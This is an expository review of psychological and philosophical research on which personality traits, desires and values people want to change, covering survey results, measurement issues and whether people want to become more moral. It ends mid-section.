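# What People Want to Change About Their Own Personalities and Motives

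## Traits, desires and the person one would like to be

People can want to change their traits, desires or values, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose Marta wants to be less anxious, to stop craving cigarettes and to care more about strangers. Anxiety is a trait, a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. A craving is a desire. Caring about strangers is a matter of values, or what she considers important in life. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied the three separately, using different methods and terms.

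Psychologists have asked tens of thousands of people whether they want different personalities, which traits they would change and what happens when they try. Philosophers have asked what it means to want different desires from the ones one has. The subject also interests people who think about advanced AI. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Anyone building such an AI would need some account of who people wish to be, and studies of the changes people want in themselves are one place to look.

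### Traits and values

Traits and values are easy to confuse because the same words are used for both. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi describe traits as how someone tends to think, feel and behave, and values as broad life goals that motivate people, who may or may not act on them. Someone can value creativity and want to be creative without doing anything creative, whereas a person with the trait does creative things. When Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies, they found that traits and values correlated in sensible patterns, but generally not strongly. Asking people which traits they want is therefore a poor way to learn which values they want.

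Marta's wish about strangers could concern either a trait or a value. She may already think strangers matter and be annoyed that she walks past them, in which case she wants to change how she behaves. Or strangers may matter less to her than she would like, and she wants to change that value. Traits and values can also influence each other. For example, someone who values kindness and keeps looking after younger siblings may make kindness a habit, and therefore a trait.

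Most research on traits uses the Big Five, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. *Self-Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 review, traces them to two lines of work. Some researchers searched the vocabularies of many languages for words that describe people, on the theory that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter. Others analyzed personality questionnaires with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. They found three broad dimensions and later added two. The labels vary partly because of this double origin. For example, many papers score emotional stability in reverse and call it neuroticism or negative emotionality.

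The table gives an everyday example of each trait. The narrower facets come from the Big Five Inventory-2, a common questionnaire, as listed in *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students*.

| Trait | Facets | Someone high in the trait, for example, |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy level | chats to people in the queue at the bakery |
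| Agreeableness | compassion, respectfulness, trust | assumes that a late friend has a good reason |
| Conscientiousness | organisation, productiveness, responsibility | pays a bill on the day it arrives |
| Emotional stability | little anxiety, depression or emotional volatility | sleeps well the night before an exam |
| Openness | aesthetic sensitivity, intellectual curiosity, creative imagination | buys a ticket for music she has never heard |

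Lasting traits can still change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, a 2026 paper, contrasts eye colour, which nobody can change by trying, with body weight, which depends on genes and surroundings and responds to diet and exercise. It places personality among the attributes that shift over a lifetime.

### Measuring a trait

Psychologists measure traits mostly by asking people to describe themselves. The full Big Five Inventory-2 has 60 sentences, twelve for each trait, such as one about keeping things neat and tidy. Participants rate how well each sentence fits them from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the scores on sentences that describe the opposite of the trait, then averages the scores for each trait.

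Scales with more sentences measure a trait more reliably. One measure of reliability is internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the sentences on one trait are related, with a maximum of 1. *Personality and Well-Being Across and Within Relationship Status*, which used the twelve-sentence scales, reports figures from .79 for agreeableness to .91 for neuroticism. The study of Italian students, which used a short version with three sentences per trait, reports figures from .60 to .69.

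Self-ratings can be inaccurate, since Marta may be wrong about herself or fill in the form during a bad week. If she reports both her anxiety and her wish to change on the same form, a low mood could raise both answers and make the two look more closely related than they are. Some researchers therefore also ask an informant, someone who knows the participant well. In Ackerman's master's thesis, *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire for Volitional Personality Change* (2025), informants judged whether the participant should change and whether the participant wanted to. Too few psychologists use informants, according to *An other perspective on personality* (2010), which pooled ratings of 44,178 people by relatives, friends and strangers.

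People's ratings of their own personalities overlap with their friends' ratings but also differ from them a good deal. Zola, Condon and Revelle, in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected 1,554 informant reports on 921 people. Agreement with the self-ratings ran from .63 to .72 for four of the traits and was .42 for openness, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. These figures are high. Körner and Schütz cite a large meta-analysis of pairs of friends in which agreement was .39 for agreeableness and .51 for extraversion. Participants in the online study opted in, which may have favoured people with close and willing friends.

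Informants are probably less useful for studying desires. A colleague can see Marta smoke, but unless she tells him, he won't know that she wishes she didn't want to.

Studies of trait change usually report their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Dividing a difference between two averages by it gives a number that researchers can compare across questionnaires, Cohen's d:

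d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

Suppose scores on a twelve-sentence neuroticism scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations is then 0.16 points, roughly what happens if someone moves two answers by one step. A fall of 0.5 standard deviations is 0.4 points, or about five answers moved by one step. For comparison, Macmillan's *Examples of Small, Medium, and Large Effect Sizes* puts the same two differences at 3 and 7.5 IQ points.

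These effect sizes can also be pictured as ranks. If scores follow a bell curve, a person of average emotional stability is ahead of 50 people in 100. A gain of 0.2 puts her ahead of 58, and a gain of 0.5 ahead of 69. For a difference between two groups, one can ask how often a random person from the higher group would outscore a random person from the lower one. Graph Paper Diaries' *Visualizing effect sizes* (2019) gives the answers as 55.6% for a difference of 0.2 and 63.8% for 0.5, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

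The statistician Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Scientifically Sound's *Cohen's d* (2017) notes that he did so reluctantly, and meant the labels for cases where there is no better basis for judgement. The guide puts the average effect in psychology at 0.4 and advises readers to check whose standard deviation was used to calculate d. If everyone in a study starts out about equally anxious, the standard deviation is small, so a modest change in points produces a large d.

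### Wanting to want

Describing Marta's wish about cigarettes requires different terms. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a particular first-order desire. Marta wants a cigarette, and she also wants not to want one. Economists tend to say "preference" where Frankfurt said "desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the further examples of an idler who would prefer not to have a preference for avoiding work, and a daydreamer who would prefer not to have a preference for what can never happen.

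Frankfurt's best-known example compares two drug addicts with the same physical addiction. One hates being addicted. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. The other may have the same conflicting desires, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he would like to act on. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and put young children and all non-human animals in the same class. In Frankfurt's view, someone is a person because he cares which of his desires he acts on, not because he is intelligent.

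The unwilling addict wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, which is narrower than a desire about a desire. To show the difference, he imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and he might even arrange beforehand that he can't. According to Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt, the doctor does not want the craving to move him to act, so his wish has no bearing on what he wants his will to be. A second-order volition also requires that the person already have the desire. A man cannot want his desire to concentrate on work to drive him unless he has some desire to concentrate.

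Other writers distinguish first-order from second-order preferences differently. Liu, who connects the idea to research on fast and slow thinking, treats first-order preferences as reflexive and second-order ones as reflective, meaning that they take values and beliefs into account. A first-order preference can still originate in a value, as when a workaholic's respect for hard work turns into a reflexive urge to keep working. Frankfurt required less reflection, allowing that people may form their second-order volitions carelessly and for reasons unrelated to morality. Ji, in *Preference over preferences*, takes an economist's approach and defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. That should be easier to observe, but it excludes Frankfurt's doctor, who wants the craving without the behaviour.

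None of these definitions settles whether Marta's wish not to crave cigarettes deserves more weight than the craving, and philosophers dispute that.

### The ideal self

Marta may also have a picture of the person she would like to be. In *Self-Discrepancy*, E. Tory Higgins (1987) described three selves. The actual self is the set of attributes that someone believes you have, the ideal self is the set that someone hopes you will have, and the ought self is the set that someone thinks you have a duty to have. That someone may be you or another person, such as a parent, spouse or close friend, so there are six combinations. Higgins gave the example of women who wanted to succeed in a profession while other people believed they ought to be housewives and mothers.

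According to the theory, people who fall short of an ideal feel disappointed and sad because something good is missing, while people who fall short of an ought feel afraid and restless because something bad is present or on its way. Higgins also complained that earlier research had confused whose ideals were being measured. Most measures of low self-esteem compared people with their own ideals, but some compared them with what they thought others wanted of them, and some didn't make clear which they used.

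In research on personality change, "ideal self" normally means a person's own ideal. Researchers can have people fill in a trait questionnaire twice, once as they are and once as they would ideally be, and take the difference. But it can still be unclear whose standpoint an answer reflects. Marta's wish to care more about strangers might be her own hope, a duty she accepts, or something her sister keeps telling her. Researchers could not tell these apart by asking only what she would like to change.

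### Wishes, goals and ideals

A change desire is a person's wish that one of their traits were different. A change goal is a change in themselves that they intend to bring about. Ackerman uses the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's definition of a goal as something a person finds desirable and intends to achieve by acting. Having a goal therefore takes more than having a wish, and people are unlikely to adopt a goal they think is out of reach. Desires and goals can conflict, as when someone who has resolved to get up early wants to sleep in.

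The research literature has largely used "goal" and "desire" to mean the same thing. Hudson and Roberts's *Goals to change personality traits* (2014) has "goals" in its title but uses "want" and "desires" in its abstract. *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age* has "desires" in its title and "change goals" in its subtitle. The wording of the question participants answered matters, because someone who agrees that she would like to be more conscientious may have no plan to become so.

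Change desires, change goals, second-order desires and ideal selves need not occur together. A man may wish he were tidier but have no plan to become so, which is a change desire without a change goal. Marta might sign up for a course to get rid of her craving while being happy with her personality, in which case she has a change goal and a second-order desire but no wish for a different trait. Goethe's Werther, one of Liu's examples, wishes he did not love Charlotte, and he can do so without planning to stop. Someone who already is the person she would like to be has an ideal self and nothing to change. A nurse on a burns ward may want to be less tender-hearted at work, even though she would ideally be someone who feels every patient's pain.

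The hardest distinction to keep is between wanting a trait and wanting the desires that usually come with it. A shop assistant may want to be more sociable because sociable people sell more. He wants to talk easily to customers but does not care whether he enjoys their company. He has a change desire, and perhaps a change goal, but no second-order desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, in which a car salesman goes further. He makes himself want the useless extras his brand offers so that he can sell them. He does have a second-order desire, though only for the sake of his job. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to want them and chooses not to act on the want. Millgram concluded that wanting the extras had never been a genuine desire.

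Trait questionnaires are poorly suited to distinguishing people who want to act more sociably from people who want to enjoy company more. Parks-Leduc and colleagues describe research in which judges rated the items in several Big Five questionnaires and found that those for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness mostly described outward behaviour. Someone who says she wants to be more extraverted has therefore said how she would like to act, but not necessarily what she would like to want.

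## How many people want to change, and which traits they choose

Estimates of how many people want to change their personalities range from about a third to nearly everyone, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Some ask about personality as a whole, some about one trait at a time, and some about dozens of small habits. Some count anyone who wishes to change, while others ask whether people intend to act on that wish.

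### Why the estimates differ

The highest figures come from the Change Goals Big Five Inventory, which Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts developed in *Goals to change personality traits*. They adapted a standard Big Five questionnaire so that people rate, for example, how much more or less talkative they want to be instead of how talkative they are. According to the psychology blog Good Medicine (2015), +2 means much more than now and 0 means no change. Negative numbers mean less. Despite its name, the inventory measures desires to change rather than goals.

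For each of the Big Five, between 87 and 97% of participants wanted more of the trait. Later accounts agree on this range but not on which traits had the highest and lowest figures. A 2015 summary by Hudson and Chris Fraley, quoted in Good Medicine, gives over 87% for extraversion and over 97% for conscientiousness. Ackerman gives 95% for conscientiousness, and *Personality Change*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, lists neuroticism as the trait that most people wanted to change. The 2015 summary is probably the best guide because Hudson also worked on the study. Hudson et al. (2018) note that rating scales of this kind generally give about 85 to 95% for each trait.

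Scoring can inflate the share of people counted as wanting to change. Suppose Marta rates eight sentences about extraversion, giving +1 to the one about being talkative and 0 to the other seven, for an average of 0.125. A researcher who counts everyone above zero will count her as wanting to be more extraverted, although she only wants to be a little more talkative.

Robinson and colleagues (2015) asked college students more directly and got lower figures. Their questionnaire, which Ackerman later adapted, lists adjectives for each trait and offers three answers: a goal to become more like this, a goal to become less like this, or no goal to change. Between 56% and 72% had a goal to become more extraverted, more conscientious, more open or less neurotic, depending on the trait. Only 4.8% had no goal to change any of the five traits. By contrast, 32% of participants in a pilot study for Ackerman's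 thesis said they would change their personality.

Because these studies differ in both their participants and their questions, Ackerman's thesis research asked the same people several versions of the question. The participants were 1,102 undergraduates at Michigan State University in autumn 2024. The form explained the difference between a desire and a goal. Students then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they wanted to change their personality, and how much they agreed that they had a goal to do so. They answered the same two questions about each trait. Ackerman counted 4 and 5 as a yes and 1 and 2 as a no, and the table leaves out students who chose 3.

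| Question about | Wants to change | Does not want to | Has a goal to change | Has no goal to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality in general | 37.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 54.3% |
| Extraversion | 56.5% | 28.3% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Emotional stability | 54.6% | 31.4% | 44.6% | 34.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 48.8% | 32.4% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| Openness | 46.8% | 30.4% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| Agreeableness | 39.2% | 38.5% | 29.4% | 45.7% |

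Asking about goals instead of desires lowers every figure by 8 to 13 percentage points. Asking about a specific trait instead of personality in general usually changes the figure more, adding 19 points for extraversion. The trait questions did not specify a direction of change, so a few of the students who said yes may have wanted to be less extraverted or less agreeable.

How a researcher combines the answers matters even more. Of the students in the table, 89.6% wanted to change at least one trait and 76.3% had a goal to do so. Only 3.9% answered no for all five traits when asked about desire, and 12.4% did when asked about goals. But when Ackerman averaged each student's answers across the five traits, 34.8% counted as wanting to change.

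The 90% figure is high partly because the more traits a questionnaire lists, the more likely people are to want to change at least one. If students' answers about the five traits were unrelated, we would expect about 97% to say yes at least once, based on the percentages in the table.

About 46% of the students disagreed that they wanted to change their personality, but about 90% said yes to changing at least one trait. So at least 36% said both that they did not want to change their personality and that they wanted to change part of it. Arithmetic does not explain this contradiction, but perhaps many people take "my personality" to mean the whole of who they are and think of shyness as a nuisance.

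Ackerman offers two other explanations. A general question may capture only what comes to mind at that moment, while a list of traits may remind people of other things they want to change, which would mean the low figures are too low. Or the list may pressure people to say yes, because they think the researcher hopes they will or feel awkward about repeatedly saying no, which would make the high figures too high. Ackerman has planned an experiment to find out whether the difference comes from the number of questions or from how specific they are.

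Individual students' desires and goals also didn't always match. Of those who wanted to change their personality in general, 19% said they had no goal to do so. Conversely, 14% of those who did not want to change their emotional stability had a goal to change it anyway, and the figure for extraversion was 10%. Ackerman doubts that careless answering explains groups of this size. These students may think they need to change for their health or happiness but wish they didn't have to. In Higgins's terms, they may be describing an ought self, and a researcher who took their goals to show what they ideally want would misread them.

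### Students in 55 countries and Hong Kong

The largest study, *Who in the world is trying to change their personality traits?* (Baranski, Gardiner and Lee, 2021), surveyed 13,278 college students in 42 languages. The students said whether they were currently trying to change an aspect of their personality, which is more demanding than wishing or intending to change. Those who said yes described the change in their own words.

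Baranski and colleagues chose this method because they suspected that rating scales overstate how much people are doing to change. Someone working through a list may agree that it would be good to be tidier, kinder and calmer without putting effort into any of them. People who have to supply their own answer are more likely to mention something that already occupies them. Baranski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Miller and colleagues as evidence that such changes do occupy people. Participants listed their ten most important personal goals, and most included at least one change to their personality, even though the ten also had to cover goals such as losing weight or earning more.

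In the international study, 60.4% of the students were trying to change. This figure gives women and men equal weight, because women outnumbered men by more than two to one and said yes a little more often (63.6% against 57.2%). The share was lowest in Kenya (21.4%) and Israel (28.2%) and highest in Thailand (81.9%) and Russia (80.8%). It was below half in only seven places, including the United States, where researchers had done nearly all the earlier work on the subject.

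The country figures are rough. The samples included 139 students from Kenya and 188 from Thailand, so the margin of error is about 7 points for Kenya and slightly less for Thailand. That is small compared with a gap of 60 points, but it makes the order of countries in the middle of the list nearly meaningless. College students also represent a different part of the population in each country. The figure varies even within the United States, where Baranski and colleagues report that earlier samples gave 67.5% for much the same question.

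Nobody has explained the differences between countries. Baranski and colleagues tested 35 national characteristics, including income per head, population density and individualism, and found no correlation that met their significance threshold of 1 in 100. When they used a more elaborate statistical model, only one characteristic met it: students were more likely to be trying to change in countries where people rate their own health as poor. But with 35 tests, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one would meet the threshold by chance. Religious students were more likely to be trying to change in India, Malaysia and Slovenia, but less likely in Latvia, Macedonia and New Zealand.

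Three research assistants read English translations of what the students had written and sorted each answer by trait and direction, with two votes out of three deciding. They counted only the first change a student mentioned. Among the 7,863 answers they sorted, the most common aims were these:

| Aim | Share of answers | Most common form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More emotional stability | 29.7% | less depression |
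| More conscientiousness | 19.7% | more productiveness |
| More extraversion | 15.9% | more sociability |
| More agreeableness | 13.5% | more compassion |
| More openness | 1.3% | more intellectual curiosity |

The narrower facets show more specifically what students wanted to change. Nearly four in five of those who wanted more extraversion wanted to be more sociable, and few wanted more energy. One student described the problem as shyness. More than half of those who wanted to be more conscientious wanted to get more done, and only 12% wanted to be better organised. Answers about emotional stability were more evenly spread over depression, anxiety and volatile moods. The assistants filed low self-esteem and a wish to be more optimistic under depression, so the category includes complaints much milder than clinical depression.

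The choice of method seems to affect the results for openness most. When the form named openness, 47% of Ackerman's sample wanted to change in it, more than for agreeableness. Hardly any of the students in the international study mentioned it unprompted. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ackerman's students could say yes to all five traits, while the research assistants in the international study counted only one change per student. But that difference applies to agreeableness too, and agreeableness still reached 13.5% in the international study. Most people seem to want to be more open mainly when a researcher suggests it.

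People gave similar answers in other studies that made them choose. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* describes a coaching programme in which 874 people picked a change and reported on it at least once. Of these, 257 chose to become more emotionally stable, 226 more conscientious and 196 more extraverted, while 63 chose to become more open. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a study in which participants could pick only three changes. They preferred sociability to assertiveness, productivity to organisation, and less anxiety or depression to steadier moods.

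Some people want less of a trait that most people admire. In the coaching programme, 57 people wanted to become less agreeable, almost as many as wanted to become more open. Among the students Baranski and colleagues surveyed, each kind of decrease accounted for less than 2% of answers. One student was naive, one could not say no, one wanted to stop being such a perfectionist, and one was trying to interrupt people less. These students had found that they had too much of a trait, or had it in the wrong situations, but they were not rejecting kindness, order or company as such.

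### Wanting more of what one lacks

People tend to want to change the traits on which they score poorly, which researchers call the compensatory pattern. Among students who were trying to change something, Baranski and colleagues found that the less extraverted were more likely to be trying to become more extraverted (r = −.23). The corresponding correlations were −.19 for emotional stability, −.16 for conscientiousness and −.08 for agreeableness. These correlations are modest, since many quiet students had other priorities and some outgoing students wanted to be even more outgoing.

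People's goals match their personality scores more closely than the broad traits suggest. Students who were trying to become more productive scored low on productiveness in particular, and students who were trying to worry less scored high on anxiety. This suggests that their goals reflect more than a vague dissatisfaction with themselves.

Daily behaviour also fits the pattern. In three of the studies in *Goals to change personality traits*, participants kept diaries, and those who wanted more of a trait tended to behave that way less often. Diaries are still self-reports, but a generally low opinion of oneself is less likely to distort a record of the day's behaviour than a rating of one's character. In *Who Wants to Become More Conscientious, More Extraverted, or Less Neurotic*, 1,196 people chose one of those three changes for a digital programme. They tended to choose the trait on which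 they were worse off, and ratings by people who knew them also helped to predict the choice.

Thielmann and de Vries (2021) pooled the earlier evidence in *Who wants to change and how?* and found that people do not want to improve equally on all desirable traits. Openness is one exception, as people with little curiosity about art or ideas do not usually want more of it. Ackerman likewise found that students low in openness were no more likely than others to want to change, whereas students low in any of the other four traits were.

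Honesty-humility, a sixth trait that some psychologists add to the Big Five, is another exception. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed. People who are low in it show little wish to have more. Fewer than 2% of the answers in the international study were about becoming more honest or humble. A separate body of research examines whether this reflects a general reluctance to improve morally.

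Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate and exploit others with a cynical disregard for morality, is an exception to the pattern. Psychologists group it with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". According to *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, an article from Hudson's university, SMU, Hudson found that most people who scored high on these traits did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. Hudson thought this made sense, since such people have an inflated view of themselves and are comfortable using others.

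In *Volitional Change in Pathological Traits*, Rufino, Hudson and Briskin (2024) studied 463 college students, focusing on traits extreme enough to cause problems, such as negative affectivity (a proneness to distress). Students with high levels of these traits generally wanted to reduce them.

One possible explanation is that people want to be rid of a trait when they are the ones who suffer from it. Ackerman's results on narcissism fit this. Vulnerable narcissists are easily hurt, ashamed and angry at criticism, and they were more likely than other students to want to change their personality (a correlation of .30). Students who craved admiration were slightly less likely to want this (−.18). The scale for vulnerable narcissism had only four sentences and poor internal consistency (.56), though Ackerman expects the link to hold with a better measure.

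If that explanation is right, the compensatory pattern reflects which shortcomings people notice and mind. A shy student is reminded of her shyness at every party, but a manipulative student may notice his manipulativeness only when it gets him what he wants, so he may have less reason to mind it.

### Age and dissatisfaction

Most of these participants were students, who might be unusually keen to change. In *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, Hudson and Fraley (2016) therefore surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. Older adults were slightly less likely to want to change and wanted slightly smaller changes, but at least 78% of people of any age wanted more of each of the five traits.

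The 78% comes from a type of rating scale that produces high figures at all ages, so the comparison between ages is more trustworthy than the figure itself. Because the study compared people of different ages at one time, Hudson and Fraley could not tell whether people want less change as they grow older or whether those born earlier always wanted less. Studies of middle-aged adults have at least found other forms of the wish to change. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (2023), for example, Gander and Wagner report a wish to change character strengths such as kindness in a German-speaking sample with a median age of 46.

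Unhappiness predicts the wish to change better than age does. In the international study, students who were prone to negative emotions were more likely to be trying to change (.24), and happy students were less likely to (−.17). Baranski and colleagues found that the link with negative emotions was about equally strong across countries. Curious and artistic students, who are high in openness, were also somewhat more likely to be trying to change, which makes it look odder that few people choose to work on openness.

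Ackerman found stronger links between wanting to change one's personality and both self-esteem (a correlation of −.42) and satisfaction with life (−.34). When the 411 students who wanted to change picked their reasons from a list, 80% chose becoming more confident, 75% chose self-esteem and 72% chose happiness. Only 20% said they were dissatisfied with their current traits.

That last figure is surprising, given how closely people's wishes match the traits they lack. Ackerman suggests that students who think about changing their personality do not think in terms of the five traits. They may also want the traits mainly for their benefits, as the shop assistant wants to be sociable in order to sell more. But the list influenced the answers. In the pilot study, where people gave reasons in their own words, self-esteem, happiness and satisfaction with life were among the least common. So it is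 hard to say how many people started out wanting to be happier and then decided that their personality was the obstacle.

People can also be dissatisfied with themselves in one area of life and content in another. They might, for instance, feel competent at work but uncomfortable in company. Rentzsch (2026), in *Actual change, perceived change, and change goals in global and domain-specific self-esteem*, followed German adults over eight years and measured their self-esteem, both overall and in particular areas. Between 399 and 634 people took part at each of five points, and their average age at the start was 47. Participants generally wanted higher self-esteem, and those with lower self-esteem wanted a bigger increase. For some areas of self-esteem, people who wanted to change also reported lower well-being.

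None of these studies can show that dissatisfaction causes the wish to change. Someone may want to change because she is unhappy, or become unhappy because she keeps noticing how far she is from the person she wants to be. A low mood on the day may also have affected people's answers about both.

### Whether people just give the desirable answer

One objection to these studies is that people may say they want to change because it makes a good impression. Wanting to improve sounds modest and mature, while saying you are fine as you are can sound smug. Participants given a list of admirable qualities may tick "more" beside each one and never think about it again.

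Some of these figures probably overstate how many people want to change, because the share rises as researchers suggest more things to want. Almost nobody mentions wanting more openness unless researchers suggest it, and reasons that people seldom gave in their own words became the most popular once they appeared on a list. It is therefore unwise to treat the 87 to 97% as the share of people with a settled wish to be different. The 60% who say they are trying to change something, and can usually name it, is a safer figure, though it may also be too high because saying so is flattering.

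Wanting to look good does not fully explain which traits people choose to change. In Sun and Goodwin's *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), 800 people wanted less change in highly admirable traits such as honesty and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for people's current levels of each trait, so already being honest does not explain it. A wish for approval also does not explain why someone would tell a psychologist that he wants to be more manipulative, or join a programme to become less agreeable.

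The compensatory pattern is weaker evidence when it rests on self-ratings alone, because differences in candour could produce it. Some participants may exaggerate how conscientious they are, which leaves them little to wish for, while more candid participants admit to being disorganised and say they want to improve. The pattern would then appear even if both groups were equally tidy.

Ratings by other people avoid this problem, because an informant does not know what the participant ticked. Ackerman had informants' ratings for 383 of the students. Students whom informants described as less emotionally stable, less extraverted or less conscientious were more likely to say that they wanted to change their traits. The links were about as strong as one would expect from two people who see the same person imperfectly. Informants were not good at guessing whether a student wanted to change, and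 their guesses had a correlation of only about .2 with what the student said.

The students do not seem to have been repeating what their friends and families told them. About 80% of informants disagreed that the student should change their personality in general. When Ackerman asked about separate traits and averaged the answers, 49% disagreed. The students had chosen their own informants, who were presumably fond of them and may have been too polite to say they should change.

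Pressure from the wider culture would be harder to detect, since friends and relatives live in the same culture. One possible sign of it in the international study is that American students were among the most likely to be trying to become more extraverted and among the least likely to be trying to become more emotionally stable. Baranski and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single country, but most of the earlier evidence came from the United States, where students' priorities were unusual.

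## Whether people want to be morally better

People who score low on honesty and humility seldom want more of either, and results like that have led to sweeping conclusions. "People don't want to be more moral!" says Jonathan Berman, a marketing professor who studies moral psychology, in London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, though his own studies support a milder claim.

Most people in these studies seem to want some moral improvement, but much less than they want to be calmer or more productive. They also tend to think well of their own morals, which explains only part of the difference.

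### A modest wish

The broadest evidence that people want to be more moral comes from Gander and Wagner, who surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 character strengths. The list is meant to name the traits that people across cultures admire. Some, such as kindness, fairness and honesty, are moral in the everyday sense, while others, such as creativity, zest and love of learning, are not especially moral. Participants rated how much more or less of each strength they wanted.

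On average, both groups wanted more of all 24 traits. The average wish across them was a little over 0.6 standard deviations above "no change". The wish for more humility was weak in both groups, as was the English speakers' wish for more prudence.

Rating scales like this one tend to inflate the wish to change, but some people mention moral changes without being shown a list, as did the students in the international study who were trying to become more compassionate. When Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues (2020) asked about empathy, most participants wished they had more concern for others. When Kemmerly and Jayawickreme gave 179 people feedback on their traits and let them choose between training in compassion and conscientiousness, 87 chose compassion.

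For *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* (2023), the psychologist Jessie Sun and four colleagues asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. About half were visitors to a website for research on moral psychology, and the rest were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The most common wish was to be more compassionate. Being less reactive came second and being more honest third, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2023) in *New study provides insights on people’s motivations to be moral*. People more often wanted to do more of something good, such as showing kindness in daily life, than less of something bad, such as judging others or picking arguments.

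The question assumed there was something to improve, so the answers cannot show how many people want to be more moral. Sun and colleagues also asked about changes people felt motivated to make, not ones they were already working on.

### Lower on the list

People usually want moral changes less than other changes to their personalities. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin had 800 people in two samples rate themselves on general morality, honesty, fairness, loyalty and purity, as well as the Big Five. Participants most wanted to be less anxious, depressed, volatile and angry, and more creative, productive and sociable, while their desire for moral change was weaker.

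The difference is larger among people's top priorities. *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority* (Reynolds, 2020) reports participants' top three goals for one of the two samples. Becoming less anxious was in the top three for 48% of participants and becoming less depressed for 44%, compared with only 9% for compassion and 3% for general morality. Because these figures show only how goals rank, someone could want very much to be kinder and still leave it out because three other things bothered her more.

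Sun and Goodwin also asked 958 people who knew the participants well what they would change about them. These friends and relatives would benefit if the participants became more honest and compassionate, but they too wanted less change on moral traits than on others. They also wanted less change overall than the participants did. Reynolds suggests that they chose whatever would make the participant's life better or happier. As in Ackerman's research, participants nominated their own informants, so people with grievances may be missing. Even so, selfishness alone cannot explain why moral change is a low priority, because people's friends give it a low priority too.

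The difference looks larger or smaller depending on which traits count as moral. For later studies of moral character, researchers asked Americans to rate the moral relevance of traits from various personality questionnaires. Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?*, an essay by one of the researchers, lists the highest-rated traits as compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability. Compassion and respectfulness belong to agreeableness, but dependability is closer to conscientiousness, which many people want more of. Anger is also hard to classify. Sun and Goodwin found that people were keen to be less angry, but classed anger as a non-moral trait. Yet when Sun and colleagues asked people to name a moral improvement, being less reactive was the second most common answer. A father who wants to stop shouting at his children may well think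 of this as becoming a better person.

Gander and Wagner's results are similarly mixed. Their participants wanted honesty, kindness, fairness, teamwork, forgiveness and humility less than the average character strength, which fits Sun and Goodwin's finding. But they also wanted prudence, judgement and spirituality less than average, and love, gratitude and bravery more. Many people would call gratitude and bravery moral.

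### What people chose to train

For some of Gander and Wagner's participants, the choice also had consequences. The German speakers had signed up for an online study, and 1,018 of them were about to start an eight-week training programme in one strength of their choice. If they had chosen evenly, 4.2% would have picked each strength.

| Strength | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Self-regulation | 16% |
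| Zest | 14% |
| Hope | 12% |
| Love | 10% |
| Perseverance | 8% |
| Humour | 8% |
| Bravery | 6% |
| Honesty | 3% |
| Gratitude | 2% |
| Kindness | 1% |
| Humility | 1% |
| Fairness | under 1% |
| Teamwork | under 1% |

These figures probably understate how much people care about moral improvement. The advertisements promised greater well-being, so the programme attracted people who wanted to feel better, and they unsurprisingly chose zest and hope. They could also choose only from the five strengths that, by their earlier ratings, they most wanted to increase, so someone for whom kindness came sixth could not choose it. Because each person could choose only one, a strength that was nearly everyone's second choice would hardly appear in the results.

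But the advertisements cannot explain the ratings in the larger group. The English speakers had come to a website for a free test of their character strengths and had not signed up for any training. They ranked the 24 strengths in much the same order as the German speakers (rank correlation of .86).

One percent of Gander and Wagner's trainees chose kindness, whereas nearly half of Kemmerly and Jayawickreme's chose compassion. The studies differed in other ways too, but an obvious reason for the contrast is the number of alternatives. Many people choose compassion when the only other option is conscientiousness, but far fewer do when they can also choose self-control, energy, hope or love.

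### Moral goals and moral character

Sun and Goodwin found that the compensatory pattern, in which people want more of what they lack, was weaker for moral traits. Beautiful Minds' *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?* explains that how honest or fair someone is is a relatively weak predictor of whether she wants to become more so.

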